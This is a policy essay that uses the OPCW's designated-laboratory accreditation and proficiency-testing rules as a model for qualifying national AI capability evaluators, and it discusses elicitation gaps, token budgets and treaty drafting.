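# OPCW designated laboratories and proficiency testing as a model for accrediting AI evaluators

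## Designated laboratories, AI evaluators and why elicitation matters

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is the international body that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. When its inspectors need a sample analysed off-site, the OPCW sends it to national laboratories approved in advance, called designated laboratories. To earn and keep that status, a laboratory must pass tests that the OPCW repeats year after year. Several governments now run organisations that do comparable work for artificial intelligence, testing whether a model can do something dangerous. Their findings depend heavily on how well they test, and two of them can examine the same model carefully and reach different answers. The OPCW scheme may offer a remedy because it holds laboratories in many countries, including some on bad terms with each other, to one standard.

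### What the Convention forbids, and when samples travel

Under Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article I General Obligations* page, each member state undertakes never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and never to help anyone else do so. It must also destroy any it already has. The treaty text published by India's national authority, the NACWC, defines a toxic chemical broadly, as any chemical whose action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals, whatever its origin. The treaty's Schedules list the chemicals to which the verification measures apply.

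Checking whether a state complies with the Chemical Weapons Convention can depend on what a soil or water sample contains. The Convention's Verification Annex, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, sets out the procedure. Staff of the inspected state or facility normally take the sample at the inspectors' request and in their presence, and the state may keep a portion. The inspectors analyse the sample on site where they can and, if they judge it necessary, send it to designated laboratories elsewhere. The Director-General, who heads the OPCW's permanent technical staff (the Secretariat), is responsible for the sample's security and confidentiality and must choose at least two laboratories to analyse it. According to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* page, such samples may come from chemical plants and storage depots, from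 investigations of alleged use, as in Syria, and from visits that a state has requested, as Britain did after the Salisbury poisoning of 2018.

The Annex gives no reason for relying on national laboratories when the OPCW has its own. The reasons probably include cost and skill. The OPCW notes that designation takes specialised infrastructure and long-term investment, and some states have already paid for both for their own defence. The other reason is probably trust, because an accused government can dismiss one laboratory's finding more easily than matching findings from two. When the OPCW (2003) rehearsed the off-site procedure, a Singaporean laboratory prepared the samples and laboratories in South Africa, Britain and the United States analysed them.

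### Accreditation, designation and proficiency testing

Accreditation is an outside body's confirmation that a laboratory's quality system meets a standard, usually ISO/IEC 17025. In a proficiency test, many laboratories examine the same items, whose contents the organiser knows, and receive grades. Designation is the Director-General's certification that a laboratory may analyse authentic samples, those from a real inspection or investigation. A laboratory needs accreditation and a record of passed tests to get designation, and it can lose designation by failing a later test. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory has held designation since 1999 through yearly tests, according to Wired-Gov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention* (2025). The Dutch accreditation council accredits the OPCW Laboratory, which organises the tests, to ISO/IEC 17043, the standard for proficiency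 test organisers, according to the OPCW's (2026) report on the fifty-eighth round, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026.

*OPCW Proficiency Test* (Konopski, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes the eighth round of testing, from late 2000. Participants received a soil sample, a water sample and an extract from a wipe, together with clean blanks for comparison. The organisers had added chemicals for the laboratories to find, known as spiking chemicals. They had also made the work harder by using soil that contained a lot of fuel oil and water that contained polyethylene glycols, which obscure the signal from other compounds. Laboratories in these rounds had 15 days to report, and needed at least two analytical techniques to agree on each identification.

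Chemists at the OPCW Laboratory analysed the same samples in parallel. They first tested the water sample in the usual way, extracting compounds with a solvent and running the extract through a gas chromatograph, and found almost nothing of interest. The two spiking chemicals stay in the water during this kind of extraction. The chemists saw them clearly only after evaporating the water and treating the residue with reagents that convert such compounds into forms the instrument can detect.

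Suppose another laboratory had stopped at the solvent extract. It would have reported in good faith that the water was clean, and an accreditation body might have found little to object to if the laboratory kept good records and calibrated its instruments well. The proficiency test exposes the mistake because the organiser knows what the sample contains. The Director-General then has grounds to withhold authentic samples from that laboratory until it does better.

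### Capability thresholds and elicitation

An AI evaluator is an organisation that tests AI models, and a national evaluator is one that a state runs or appoints, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI has tested frontier models, the most capable of their time, since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its results matter most when a rule depends on them, as with a capability threshold, which is a level of measured ability at which a rule or agreement takes effect. For example, a law might require stronger safeguards for any model that completes a given share of hacking tasks, or two states might agree to notify each other before releasing such a model.

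A language model has no single score to compare with such a threshold, because its performance on a task varies with its instructions, its tools, how long it may work and how many times it may try. Elicitation means adjusting these conditions, and sometimes training the model further, to draw out its best performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) sets the target at what a motivated bad actor could plausibly achieve with comparable effort. One concern it raises is that a developer who skips elicitation may release a model and then, when somebody finds a new technique, learn that the safeguards were too weak. It also concedes that some further improvement is always possible, so there is no clear point at which to stop, and it leaves open how much elicitation is appropriate.

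Written instructions help only up to a point. AISI staff use a checklist that covers fixing gross failures, giving the model suitable tools and trying all the known prompting techniques, but they treat the more intuitive and creative parts of the job as norms that evolve with experience. An auditor can verify that an evaluator has a checklist, but it's much harder to verify from documents that its staff are good at the intuitive part. Accreditation alone would probably leave the same gap here as in the water sample.

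The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance an evaluator obtained from a model and the best performance possible. Researchers cannot observe that best performance directly, but they can test the same model with a weaker and a stronger procedure. The difference between the two scores is the minimum size of the gap left by the weaker procedure.

### The same models under small and large budgets

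McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led from AISI, did this on a fairly large scale. Their main experiment ran six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with the same supporting software. They varied the token budget, which is the total text, measured in word fragments called tokens, that a model may read and write in one attempt, including its reasoning. Models also got summaries of their earlier work when the record grew too long, and could submit an answer up to 999 times. Depending on the condition, the model was told after each submission either whether its answer was right or only that it had been saved. Each model tried each task five times in each condition.

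The table gives McFadyen and colleagues' figures for the average gain across the models when the budget increases from the one published evaluations typically use (the upper end, where budgets vary) to the larger one.

| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 |
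| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 |
| HealthBench | Clinical reasoning | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 |

So the budget mattered a great deal on two benchmarks and hardly at all on the rest. The large gains are also imprecise (the FrontierMath figure has an uncertainty of ±11.0 and rests on only 12 problems). The table understates how much TerminalBench results depend on the budget, because published evaluations have used from about 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens and the table starts from the top of that range. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, a press account of AISI's results, reports that success on the two software benchmarks rose by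 about 25 percent between one and ten million tokens. Two evaluators could both follow published practice and get results at opposite ends of that rise.

Choices other than budget also moved scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model resubmit added 25.2 points when it learned whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when it did not. Which condition is fair depends on the danger being tested, because a hacker usually finds out at once whether a break-in worked, while someone with an exam question has no answer key. The scoring rule matters too. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct. When they counted only the first or last submission in the condition without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks.

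The problem is clearest in cybersecurity, where a threshold is also most likely to have practical consequences. On a set of 71 hacking exercises with a cap of 50 million tokens, all ten models in the study were still improving when the budget ran out, so the results don't show where their scores would level off. The techniques were deliberately simple and not tailored to particular benchmarks, so the study reports even the highest scores as a lower bound on what these models could do.

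An earlier joint exercise by an international network of government institutes suggested the opposite, according to *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). For the cybersecurity part, teams from Britain, the European Union and Australia ran two openly available models on two sets of hacking exercises, all starting with ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Tokens beyond the first million added almost nothing to the results. Doubling the limit to 5 million barely changed one model's success rate on the harder set, even though that model had reached the original limit in about 81 percent of its failures there.

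Both findings can be right about the models concerned. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the AI security company Irregular, AISI says that a larger token budget rarely changed results until recently, but that this appears to have been changing for frontier models since November 2025. About 8 percent of the tasks it ran were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. An evaluator could reasonably have taken the joint exercise's settings as good practice, but if it had applied them to a newer model, it would have missed that the model could solve those tasks.

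### How two honest evaluators come to disagree

A threshold can be expressed as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which a model's success rate drops to half. The Decoder reports that one current model's horizon was about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens and roughly four hours at 50 million. If two states had agreed on special precautions for any model with a horizon above two hours, an evaluator using the smaller number of tokens would have placed this model well below the threshold, and one using the larger number would have placed it well above. Both could have been unbiased and made no error in the ordinary sense. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) argues that a claim about capability that omits how the testers elicited it is really a claim about a testing configuration.

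The budgets need not be anywhere near that far apart. AISI offers the illustration of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent at 50 million, and it also found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points. Put together, these give a success rate, with the budget $B$ in millions of tokens, of

$$S(B) = 5 + 25 \cdot \frac{\log (B/2)}{\log 25}$$

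which is about 5.4 points per doubling. Now place a threshold at 20 percent. An evaluator that allows 10 million tokens measures 17.5 percent and reports that the model is under it. One that allows 20 million measures 22.9 percent and reports the opposite. The crossing point is near 14 million tokens, a number that neither of them had any reason to know in advance. (This is arithmetic on an illustration, and real scores would add sampling noise on top.)

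An honest evaluator has a financial reason to stop early. A single attempt at 50 million tokens cost AISI only about $10 on average, but a trustworthy estimate needs many tasks, each attempted several times. At that average, a hundred tasks with ten attempts each would cost about $10,000 for one model in one configuration, and trying different prompts and tools multiplies the cost.

Friendly institutes can handle a disagreement like this by comparing settings, but it is a more serious problem between rivals. If a rival's evaluator reports a low score for the rival's own model, a government can't tell from the score alone whether the cause was a small budget, mediocre prompting or bad faith, and it has good reason to suspect bad faith. Publishing the settings would help show whether the budget was small, but would show much less about the quality of the prompting.

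The joint exercise set out to study methods, not to grade the institutes against a known answer, so it did not establish how good each one was. In an OPCW-style round, the organiser would give every evaluator the same reference model, whose capability on set tasks had been established beforehand, and mark each evaluator by how much of that capability it drew out. Some rounds might have to be blind tests, which evaluators can't tell apart from their ordinary work, since anyone may try harder when they know they are being graded. Few people have written directly about whether such tests, repeated often enough, could keep evaluators in rival states equally good at elicitation while the methods themselves improve.

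Skill at elicitation is harder to test than skill at chemical analysis. The organiser of a chemical test knows which compounds were put in the sample, and that list doesn't change. With a reference model, the organiser knows only the best performance anyone has elicited so far. If someone finds a better method, the answer key is out of date, and an organiser who keeps using it will pass evaluators who missed capabilities the new method reveals.

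## Deciding which rules go in the treaty and which in working documents

An organiser who wants to keep the answer key current must be able to change the tests, perhaps several times a year, but governments will hesitate to join an agreement whose rules officials can rewrite after they sign. The OPCW handles this by dividing its rules on designated laboratories among four kinds of document: the treaty, decisions by all the member states, guidelines from a smaller council of states, and the Secretariat's own procedures. States closely control changes to the treaty, while the Secretariat can revise its procedures and then tell them.

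### The treaty text

Part II of the Verification Annex, in the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, contains very little about laboratories. Paragraph 56 makes the Director-General responsible for certifying them and for overseeing their equipment, procedures and quality control. He must follow procedures approved by the Conference of the States Parties, the assembly of all the member states. Under paragraph 58, the Secretariat must describe in the inspection report the equipment and methods that the laboratories used. These paragraphs set no pass mark and do not require accreditation or proficiency tests, so the drafters left others to work out the standard of competence.

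The Chemical Weapons Convention is hard to amend. Under Article XV, member states consider an ordinary amendment only if a third of them support doing so. To take effect, the amendment then needs votes in favor from a majority of all member states, no votes against, and ratification by every state that voted for it. A single opposing government can therefore block it.

Purely administrative or technical changes to the annexes follow an easier route. The Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, has 90 days to recommend a proposal, and the member states have another 90 days to object. If none does, the change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces its approval, unless the states set another period. The process takes about a year if everyone uses the time allowed. If any state objects, the proposal goes to the next session of the Conference.

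In practice, a change to Schedule 1, one of the treaty's lists of chemicals, took nearly 20 months from proposal to effect, even though it followed the Salisbury poisoning. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed the change on 16 October 2018, and the Conference adopted it on 27 November 2019, according to the Government of Canada's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2021). New controls covering the Novichok agent used in Salisbury took effect on 7 June 2020, as Britain's ambassador told the Council (Wilson, in *94nd session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*).

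The drafters also excluded some provisions from the easier route, including all of Part X, on challenge inspections (which one member state can demand at a site in another), and parts of the annex on confidentiality. Part II isn't excluded, so states could probably add a technical rule about laboratories to paragraph 56 without a full amendment. They have put such rules in lower-level documents instead.

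### Decisions by all the member states

The Conference adopted the main rules on 22 May 1997, at its first session. The shortest, C-I/DEC.61, required laboratories to have a quality system, gain accreditation and regularly succeed in proficiency tests (OPCW, 1997). C-I/DEC.65 set how many tests a laboratory must take and how its results are converted into grades (OPCW, 1997).

In the OPCW's *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing* (1997), or C-I/DEC.62, governments fixed the 15-day deadline, the two-technique requirement, the points for each correct answer and the rule that a laboratory fails the whole test if it reports even one chemical that isn't there. They also assumed that the spiking chemicals would be present at 1 to 10 parts per million or higher. So the OPCW started with a good deal of technical detail at the political level, rather than leaving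 most of it to working papers.

The Conference can change any of this with a new decision, which no state has to ratify. It can vote when its members fail to agree, but voting does some political damage, as it did in June 2018. CBW Events, a chronicle of chemical and biological weapons diplomacy, recounts that a special session that month had to vote to empower the OPCW to name those responsible for chemical attacks.

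### Guidelines from the Council

The Conference's 1997 decisions left open which grades a laboratory needed to keep its designation. The Director-General set the cut-off in a 1998 notice, the OPCW's *Designation of Laboratories for the Analysis of Authentic Samples*. He announced that he would accept three As, or two As and a B, and said when he would withdraw designation.

Eighteen months later, the states set the rules themselves. The Conference asked the Council for guidelines on 19 May 2000, and the Council adopted them on 28 June as EC-XX/DEC.3. The Director-General was applying them by 4 August, when the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Samples* (2000) reported that 12 laboratories had kept their status and one had gained it. The Council kept his cut-off but also allowed temporary suspension, whereas his notice had provided only for withdrawal.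 The states probably wanted a say in the rules because each might one day have to explain why its own laboratory had lost its place.

Moving the rules up a level made them harder to adjust. Under the guidelines, every designated laboratory had to take part in a test each year, even if it was busy analysing real samples for the OPCW, and the Director-General had no power to waive this. The rule stood for fifteen years without an exception. The OPCW's *Additional Guidelines on the Designation of Laboratories* (2015) then allowed good work on authentic samples to earn an A in the next test. The decision itself took less than three months. The Council recommended the change on 8 October 2015, the Conference adopted it on 2 December, and it took effect on 1 January 2016.

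The Council can also decide by vote, so a few opponents can't block a decision, though one could block an amendment. The Council approved a decision on Syria's possession and use of chemical weapons by 29 to 3, with 9 of its 41 members abstaining, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. It also still decides some quite technical matters, such as removing entries from the OPCW's database of reference measurements, which it was doing in July 2025 (OPCW's *Lists of Approved Data Recommended for Removal* (2025)).

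### The Secretariat's procedures

The day-to-day rules for running a test are in a standard operating procedure and a set of work instructions, which the Secretariat revises itself. The OPCW (2023) listed these documents by number in its invitation to a round in late 2023.

Revising a working document can change even how strictly test results are judged. After the third official test, in 1997, the Secretariat proposed stricter requirements for judging results. Only a few laboratories commented, and it went ahead with help from a Dutch and a Finnish laboratory. The Director-General informed the member states of the new version in the OPCW's *Revised Standard Operating Procedure for Evaluation of the Results* (1998), and it applied from the next test on.

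The revision included a table interpreting the Conference's criteria. The Conference had required two different techniques for each identification, and the table counts two types of mass spectrometer attached to a gas chromatograph as one technique. The Conference had asked for a chemical's formula, registry number and name, but the table accepts any two of the three if they are correct and consistent. It also widened the definition of a false positive, so that a laboratory could fail for reporting an impurity that really was in the sample if it had misread its data. That seems fair, because the laboratory was right by luck, but it changed which laboratories fail, and no state voted on the change.

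The Conference has since openly accepted this sort of change. Its 2015 exception requires work that meets the standards in "the current set of quality documents maintained by the Secretariat", so the requirement changes whenever the Secretariat revises those documents.

A similar reference explains the one real difference between the designation criteria in two recent status notes. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for Authentic Environmental Sample Analysis* (2021) asked for a quality system under the 2005 edition of ISO/IEC 17025. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) asks for the 2017 edition. In 1998 the Director-General had cited two older standards, ISO/IEC Guide 25 and EN 45001. The Conference never had to act, because in 1997 it had required only an "internationally recognised" system and left the standards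 bodies to revise the content. (The OPCW was slow to follow them, since its 2021 note cited an edition that was already four years out of date.)

The requirement to participate in three of the last five tests dates from 1997, but the 2026 note also looks stricter because it lists this as a separate condition, which the 2021 note did not. For the rule on grades, the 2021 note cites a paragraph of C-I/DEC.65 that doesn't contain it, while the 2026 note correctly cites the Council's guidelines. The wrong citation would have made it harder for a government in 2021 to check why its laboratory had failed.

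### Sorting an AI testing regime

An AI agreement that relied on designated evaluators would need at least five sets of rules. The OPCW's experience suggests a rough allocation:

| Part of the regime | Where it could go | How it would change | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to admit evaluators | Treaty | Full amendment only | A vague duty lets a state offer only a version of the model that refuses dangerous requests |
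| Capability threshold | Treaty for the danger and the consequence, annex for the number | Annex change if nobody objects | A state with a model near the line objects |
| Criteria for designating evaluators | Decision by all members | New decision, by vote if necessary | Nobody can waive a rule that no longer fits |
| Design of proficiency tests | Secretariat's documents, with grading rules from a council | Notice to members; council decision for grades | The Secretariat makes the tests easier without anybody noticing |
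| Elicitation procedure | Secretariat's documents | Notice to members | A new procedure changes which models cross the threshold |

The duty to admit evaluators resembles the rules on challenge inspections, which the Convention's drafters excluded from the easier amendment procedure, and it probably deserves the same protection. The treaty would have to specify what access evaluators get. If it required only "testing", each state could decide whether its own evaluators, or a rival's, could train the model further.

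The elicitation procedure is hard to assign to either the treaty or the working documents. In the 1997 performance criteria, the Conference stated that nothing in them counted as an interpretation of the Convention or a precedent for it. It could say this because a laboratory's method doesn't change what is in the soil. If the Secretariat tightens its rules on mass spectrometers, some laboratories may fail, but the list of forbidden chemicals stays the same. With an AI model, whoever writes the elicitation procedure also decides, in effect, how capable a model must be before the treaty applies to it, so the same disclaimer would be false in an AI agreement.

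Under the Convention, the Secretariat keeps a list of equipment that inspectors may carry to a site, the Conference approves the list, and the inspected state may refuse anything that doesn't match it. This works tolerably for instruments that change slowly. If states had to approve each elicitation tool this way, a state could refuse a new prompting method because the list was last year's, just when the method would be most informative.

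Paragraph 58 seems a better model. It leaves the choice of method open but requires the Secretariat to report in detail what the laboratories did. A treaty could require every evaluator to report its budget, tools, prompts and scoring rule without prescribing any of them. This legal duty would address Gringras and Salahshoor's complaint about capability claims that omit how testers elicited the capabilities, but it would not settle which procedure should count.

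### What one draft AI agreement delegates

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes a different approach to the same difficulty. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards AI far beyond human ability. The coalition would prohibit training runs that use more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and require approval and monitoring for those between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$.

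Scher and colleagues allow the thresholds to change after the agreement takes effect. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and verification. They want modifications to need the approval of few parties, so that the agreement can respond quickly. The thresholds, the most important numbers in the regime, would be set at a much lower level of authority than under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by a body that starts with two members instead of by every state that might object.

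The arrangement would be fast when the two agree, but it could be slower than the OPCW when they don't, because neither can outvote the other. Other member states would have to live under limits they had no part in changing, which is more to ask of them than accepting a revised laboratory procedure.

Counting FLOP also avoids the elicitation problem, at least at first, because two honest inspectors who know how long a set of chips ran on training should get about the same total. But compute is a stand-in for capability, and Scher and colleagues point out that better algorithms and data will make a model trained at the limit in later years more capable than one trained at the limit today. Somebody therefore has to lower the limit from time to time, and to decide how far, they would presumably want evaluators to test what the newer models can do.

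### One clause, written two ways

Suppose two rival states agree to warn each other before releasing a model that is good at hacking. A negotiator who wants the details in the treaty might write:

*Each party shall notify the other before releasing a model that solves 20 percent of the agreed hacking tasks with 10 million tokens per attempt.*

The illustrative model from earlier scores 17.5 percent at that budget, so its developer can release it without notice. Both the developer and the rival can work this out in advance without trusting a secretariat, and any dispute between them would be about a fairly narrow question of fact. This matters a lot to two states on bad terms, and this version may be the only one they would sign.

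If serious attackers start spending 50 million tokens per attempt, the same model solves 30 percent of the tasks for them, and the clause still exempts it. Raising the figure by the Convention's easier route would take up to a year, even with every state's consent. A state whose developers had several models scoring between 17.5 and 30 percent would have a strong reason to object, which would send the matter to a conference. AISI says large budgets began to matter more around November 2025, so an agreement signed before then could easily have locked in a figure that looked generous at the time.

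The other negotiator would write:

*Each party shall notify the other before releasing a model that solves 20 percent of the agreed hacking tasks when a designated evaluator tests it under the current procedure.*

This clause lets the secretariat update the test. If it raises the budget from 10 to 20 million tokens, the model scores 22.9 percent and the duty to notify applies. But the duty then applies because officials edited a document. The OPCW's 1998 revision is a weaker precedent for this than it looks, since the new definition of a false positive affected the laboratories and changed no state's obligations. Here the edit changes what a government owes its rival. A state that came off worse would reasonably object that it never agreed to the change, and would start to scrutinize the secretariat's hiring.

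As a compromise, the treaty could specify the attacker that both states are worried about and leave the method to the secretariat. For example, the clause could refer to what a model can do for someone who spends $2 per attempt. At AISI's average of about $10 for 50 million tokens, $2 buys 10 million tokens, and the model scores 17.5 percent. If the price of running the model halves, $2 buys 20 million tokens and the score rises to 22.9 percent. Both states could foresee this kind of change when they signed.

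Using a dollar figure has at least two problems. Developers often set the price of using their own models, so a developer could stay under the threshold by charging evaluators more. The treaty would have to refer to the cost of the computing instead, which is harder to check. The dollar figure also covers only the budget, so the procedure would still need revising as prompts and tools improve.

For those revisions, the default outcome matters more than which document contains the rule. Under Article XV, one state's objection is enough to stop a technical change from passing automatically. An AI agreement could reverse this, so that the secretariat's revision takes effect from the next round of tests unless a council votes it down. A handful of unhappy states could not block a revision in a council of 41. If the council had only two members, a revision would have to stand unless both rejected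 it. Each government would then sometimes have to accept a procedure that it disliked and the other didn't, and it's not obvious that either would do so for a threshold it cared about.

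## Admitting, suspending and readmitting evaluators

Once a treaty duty depends on a designated evaluator's findings, every government will want its own evaluator designated and will want to know how a rival's evaluator qualified. The OPCW handles this with a short rule about proficiency-test grades. It publishes the grades, so any member state can check whether the Director-General has applied the rule.

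### Getting on the list

Any laboratory in any member state can seek designation, according to the OPCW's page on designated laboratories. The Secretariat calls for nominations before a round of tests, as it did in July 2025 for a round starting that October (OPCW, 2025). It issues these calls in the series of notes it uses to inform member states, so a laboratory probably needs its government's support from the outset.

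The Director-General then considers three things. The laboratory must hold accreditation, normally to ISO/IEC 17025, that covers the analysis of chemical warfare agents and related compounds. It must have taken part in at least three of the last five tests. It must also have scored three As, or two As and a B, in its last three tests, which are graded from A to D, with failure below D.

The OPCW holds about two rounds of proficiency testing a year. The fifty-sixth ran from October 2024 to March 2025 (OPCW, 2025). The fifty-seventh ran from April to August 2025, and the fifty-eighth ended in March 2026. A new laboratory that entered all three and did well each time would have needed about a year and a half to qualify.

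Many newcomers probably take longer. Algeria's laboratory, part of the national gendarmerie, got a D in 2021. It took one of the 2022 tests as an ungraded trial, then earned a B and two As. By August 2024 it was on the list.

The OPCW helps new laboratories prepare for proficiency tests. They usually start with an easier exercise, the Chemical Analysis Competency Test. Laboratories in developing economies, or in economies in transition, can also apply to a scheme described in the OPCW's *Laboratory Twinning and Assistance Programme* (2020). The Secretariat can pair the applicant with a laboratory that is designated, or was for a long time. Experts visit for up to three days to find weak points, and mentors come for up to a week to work with the staff on particular procedures. The Secretariat can also pay for reference chemicals, equipment and small repairs. It accepts only laboratories that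 already have the staff and instruments to compete in the near future, so the scheme does little for a country starting from nothing.

### Staying on the list

A designated laboratory can meet the yearly requirement by taking a proficiency test, or by helping the Secretariat prepare the samples or evaluate the results. It apparently can't withdraw without penalty after seeing that the samples are hard. The only excused withdrawal in the OPCW's recent tables was in 2023, when the Norwegian laboratory pulled out before receiving any samples.

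Under the 2015 exception, a laboratory busy with authentic samples can receive an A in the next test without taking it, provided it meets three conditions set by the OPCW. The laboratory must have correctly identified the spiking chemicals in control samples, which the Secretariat sends along with the authentic ones. Its analysis and report must meet the standard of an ordinary test, and the job must have involved at least as much work as a test. The control samples matter most because the Secretariat doesn't know what is in the authentic samples and so can't grade a laboratory on them.

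Laboratories often use the exception. The OPCW's August 2024 status note marks each grade that a laboratory received this way. If the mark has kept its meaning, the March 2026 note contains 16 such grades, given to 12 laboratories over six rounds. The French laboratory, the Dutch laboratory and one of the two Chinese laboratories each received two of their last three grades this way, so they have kept their places mostly by doing real work that included a small test.

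The March 2026 table also suggests that the Director-General doesn't apply the three-in-five condition to laboratories already on the list. Seven of them, including the Swedish, German and Turkish ones, have good grades but took only two of the last five tests, even counting exempted rounds as taken, and none seems to have been suspended for it. A laboratory that takes one test a year, as the yearly rule allows, will sometimes have taken only two of the last five, so the two conditions would conflict if both applied to everyone. The status note doesn't specify which conditions apply only to newcomers. An AI scheme should probably specify this, since a government whose evaluator had just lost its place would look for this kind of inconsistency.

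### Losing a place and getting it back

The Director-General's rule in 1998 was to withdraw a laboratory's designation for a single C, D or failure, a second B within three tests, a missed year, lost accreditation or mistakes on control samples. Under the Council's guidelines of 2000, a suspended laboratory remains designated and can do some other work for the OPCW, but the Director-General sends it no authentic samples until its grades meet the criterion again. When the OPCW first reported under these guidelines, in August 2000, it had 13 designated laboratories and had suspended three of them, in China, the Czech Republic and South Korea, each for a C.

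By March 2026 the list had grown to 29 laboratories in 24 states, with four suspended. The status note doesn't name the four, but it prints everyone's grades, and exactly four laboratories fail the rule:

| Laboratory | Grades from 2023 to March 2026, oldest first | Shortest way back |
|---|---|---|
| India (CSIR-Indian Institute of Chemical Technology) | A, C, C, B | Two As |
| Japan (Ground Self-Defense Force Chemical School) | A, C, C, B | Two As |
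| Romania (CBRN defence research centre) | B, D, C, B | Two As |
| Poland (CBRN Area Control Centre) | A, A, C | Three tests, with two As and at worst a B |

India's other laboratory, at the Defence Research and Development Establishment, had straight As. For the first three in the table, one more A would leave a C in the last three grades, and a second would make them B, A, A, which passes. Poland's record looks the best of the four, yet Poland has the longest way to go, because its C is the most recent grade and has to drop out of the window. If the rounds keep to their usual months, the first three could return around March 2027 and Poland around August 2027, two years after the test it did badly in. (Poland also sat out the fifty-eighth round, which cost it half a year.)

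In general, a laboratory that gets a C cannot receive real samples until it has finished three more tests, however well it does in them. A B is a warning, because the laboratory then needs As in its next two tests. Skipping rounds doesn't remove a low grade, because the rule counts the laboratory's own last three tests, not the last three rounds.

The rule doesn't distinguish a laboratory that did poorly once from one that has done poorly for years. Poland's laboratory has been suspended before. It failed outright in 2021, then earned an A, a B and an A, and was back in good standing by August 2024. Romania's laboratory got a C in 2022, followed by a B, a D, a C and a B, so it has probably been suspended for more than three years, but it is still on the list. Neither status note limits how long a suspension can last, though the OPCW can withdraw designation altogether.

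Algeria's laboratory left the list of designated laboratories between August 2024 and March 2026. The later note covers only current laboratories and doesn't include a reason. The laboratory had not taken the first proficiency test of 2024, so it needed to take the second, or earn credit some other way, to meet the yearly testing requirement. It may have missed that test, done badly in it, or lost its accreditation. Its departure left Africa without a designated laboratory for environmental samples.

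### What the same rule would do to AI evaluators

Leading developers release a new model about every two months on average (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). Each developer would therefore release about nine models during the year and a half a new evaluator needs to qualify, and an evaluator in Poland's position would miss about twelve. By the time a new evaluator qualified, its oldest grade would also describe its skill with methods that others might have since abandoned. Quarterly rounds would cut the time to qualify to well under a year, but each evaluator would then spend much more of its time and computing resources on tests. The yearly rule would also be too loose, because an evaluator could go from January of one year to December of the next without showing that it had kept up.

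The OPCW's exception for busy laboratories might reduce this burden, but only if the real assignment included a reference model, the equivalent of a control sample. When an evaluator tests a new model, nobody knows how much of the model's capability the evaluator failed to draw out, so good work on that model can't earn a grade by itself. Ideally, the evaluator wouldn't know which model was the reference. Evaluators would also have to commit to a round before seeing the reference model, as OPCW laboratories apparently do. Otherwise, an evaluator worried about its result could look at the reference model and then claim to be too busy to take part.

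Suspending an evaluator leaves open what to do about its earlier results, a problem that is less acute in chemistry. Suppose an evaluator tests a model in March, reports that it is below the threshold, and then does badly in a proficiency test in June because its staff haven't learned a new way of giving models tools. The March result is suspect, and the developer may still be selling access to the model. A sensible rule would have another evaluator retest every model that the suspended one had cleared since its last good grade. The published OPCW rules on suspension concern future samples and contain no such step, perhaps because at least two laboratories analyse each sample.

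A suspended AI evaluator also needs a way to be readmitted. Twinning could work between friendly institutes, with one sending staff to show the other how it sets up its tests. A common fund could cover computing costs, which might be the main obstacle for a smaller country. Twinning seems much less likely between rivals, because the mentor would be teaching the other institute how to get a model to perform dangerous tasks well. A government may not want to improve a rival's skill at that, even when the scheme would benefit.

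### Who qualifies AI evaluators today

The existing national evaluators have their role because their governments appointed them. Britain has AISI, and teams from the European Union and Australia joined it in the cybersecurity part of the joint exercise described earlier. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and two federal proposals would give it a role in qualifying others. If a scheme followed the OPCW, China could nominate any body it liked. Its two designated chemical laboratories belong to the Research Institute of Chemical Defence and the Academy of Military Medical Sciences, and the OPCW's criteria cover only their competence, not their independence from the state.

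Kalkar and colleagues, writing about private evaluators in the United States, state that neither the criteria nor the institutions to accredit or certify individual professionals as AI evaluators exist yet. They say much the same about the standards for competence and valid methods that an organisation's designation would depend on. So no outside body can yet confirm that a national institute is good at elicitation either.

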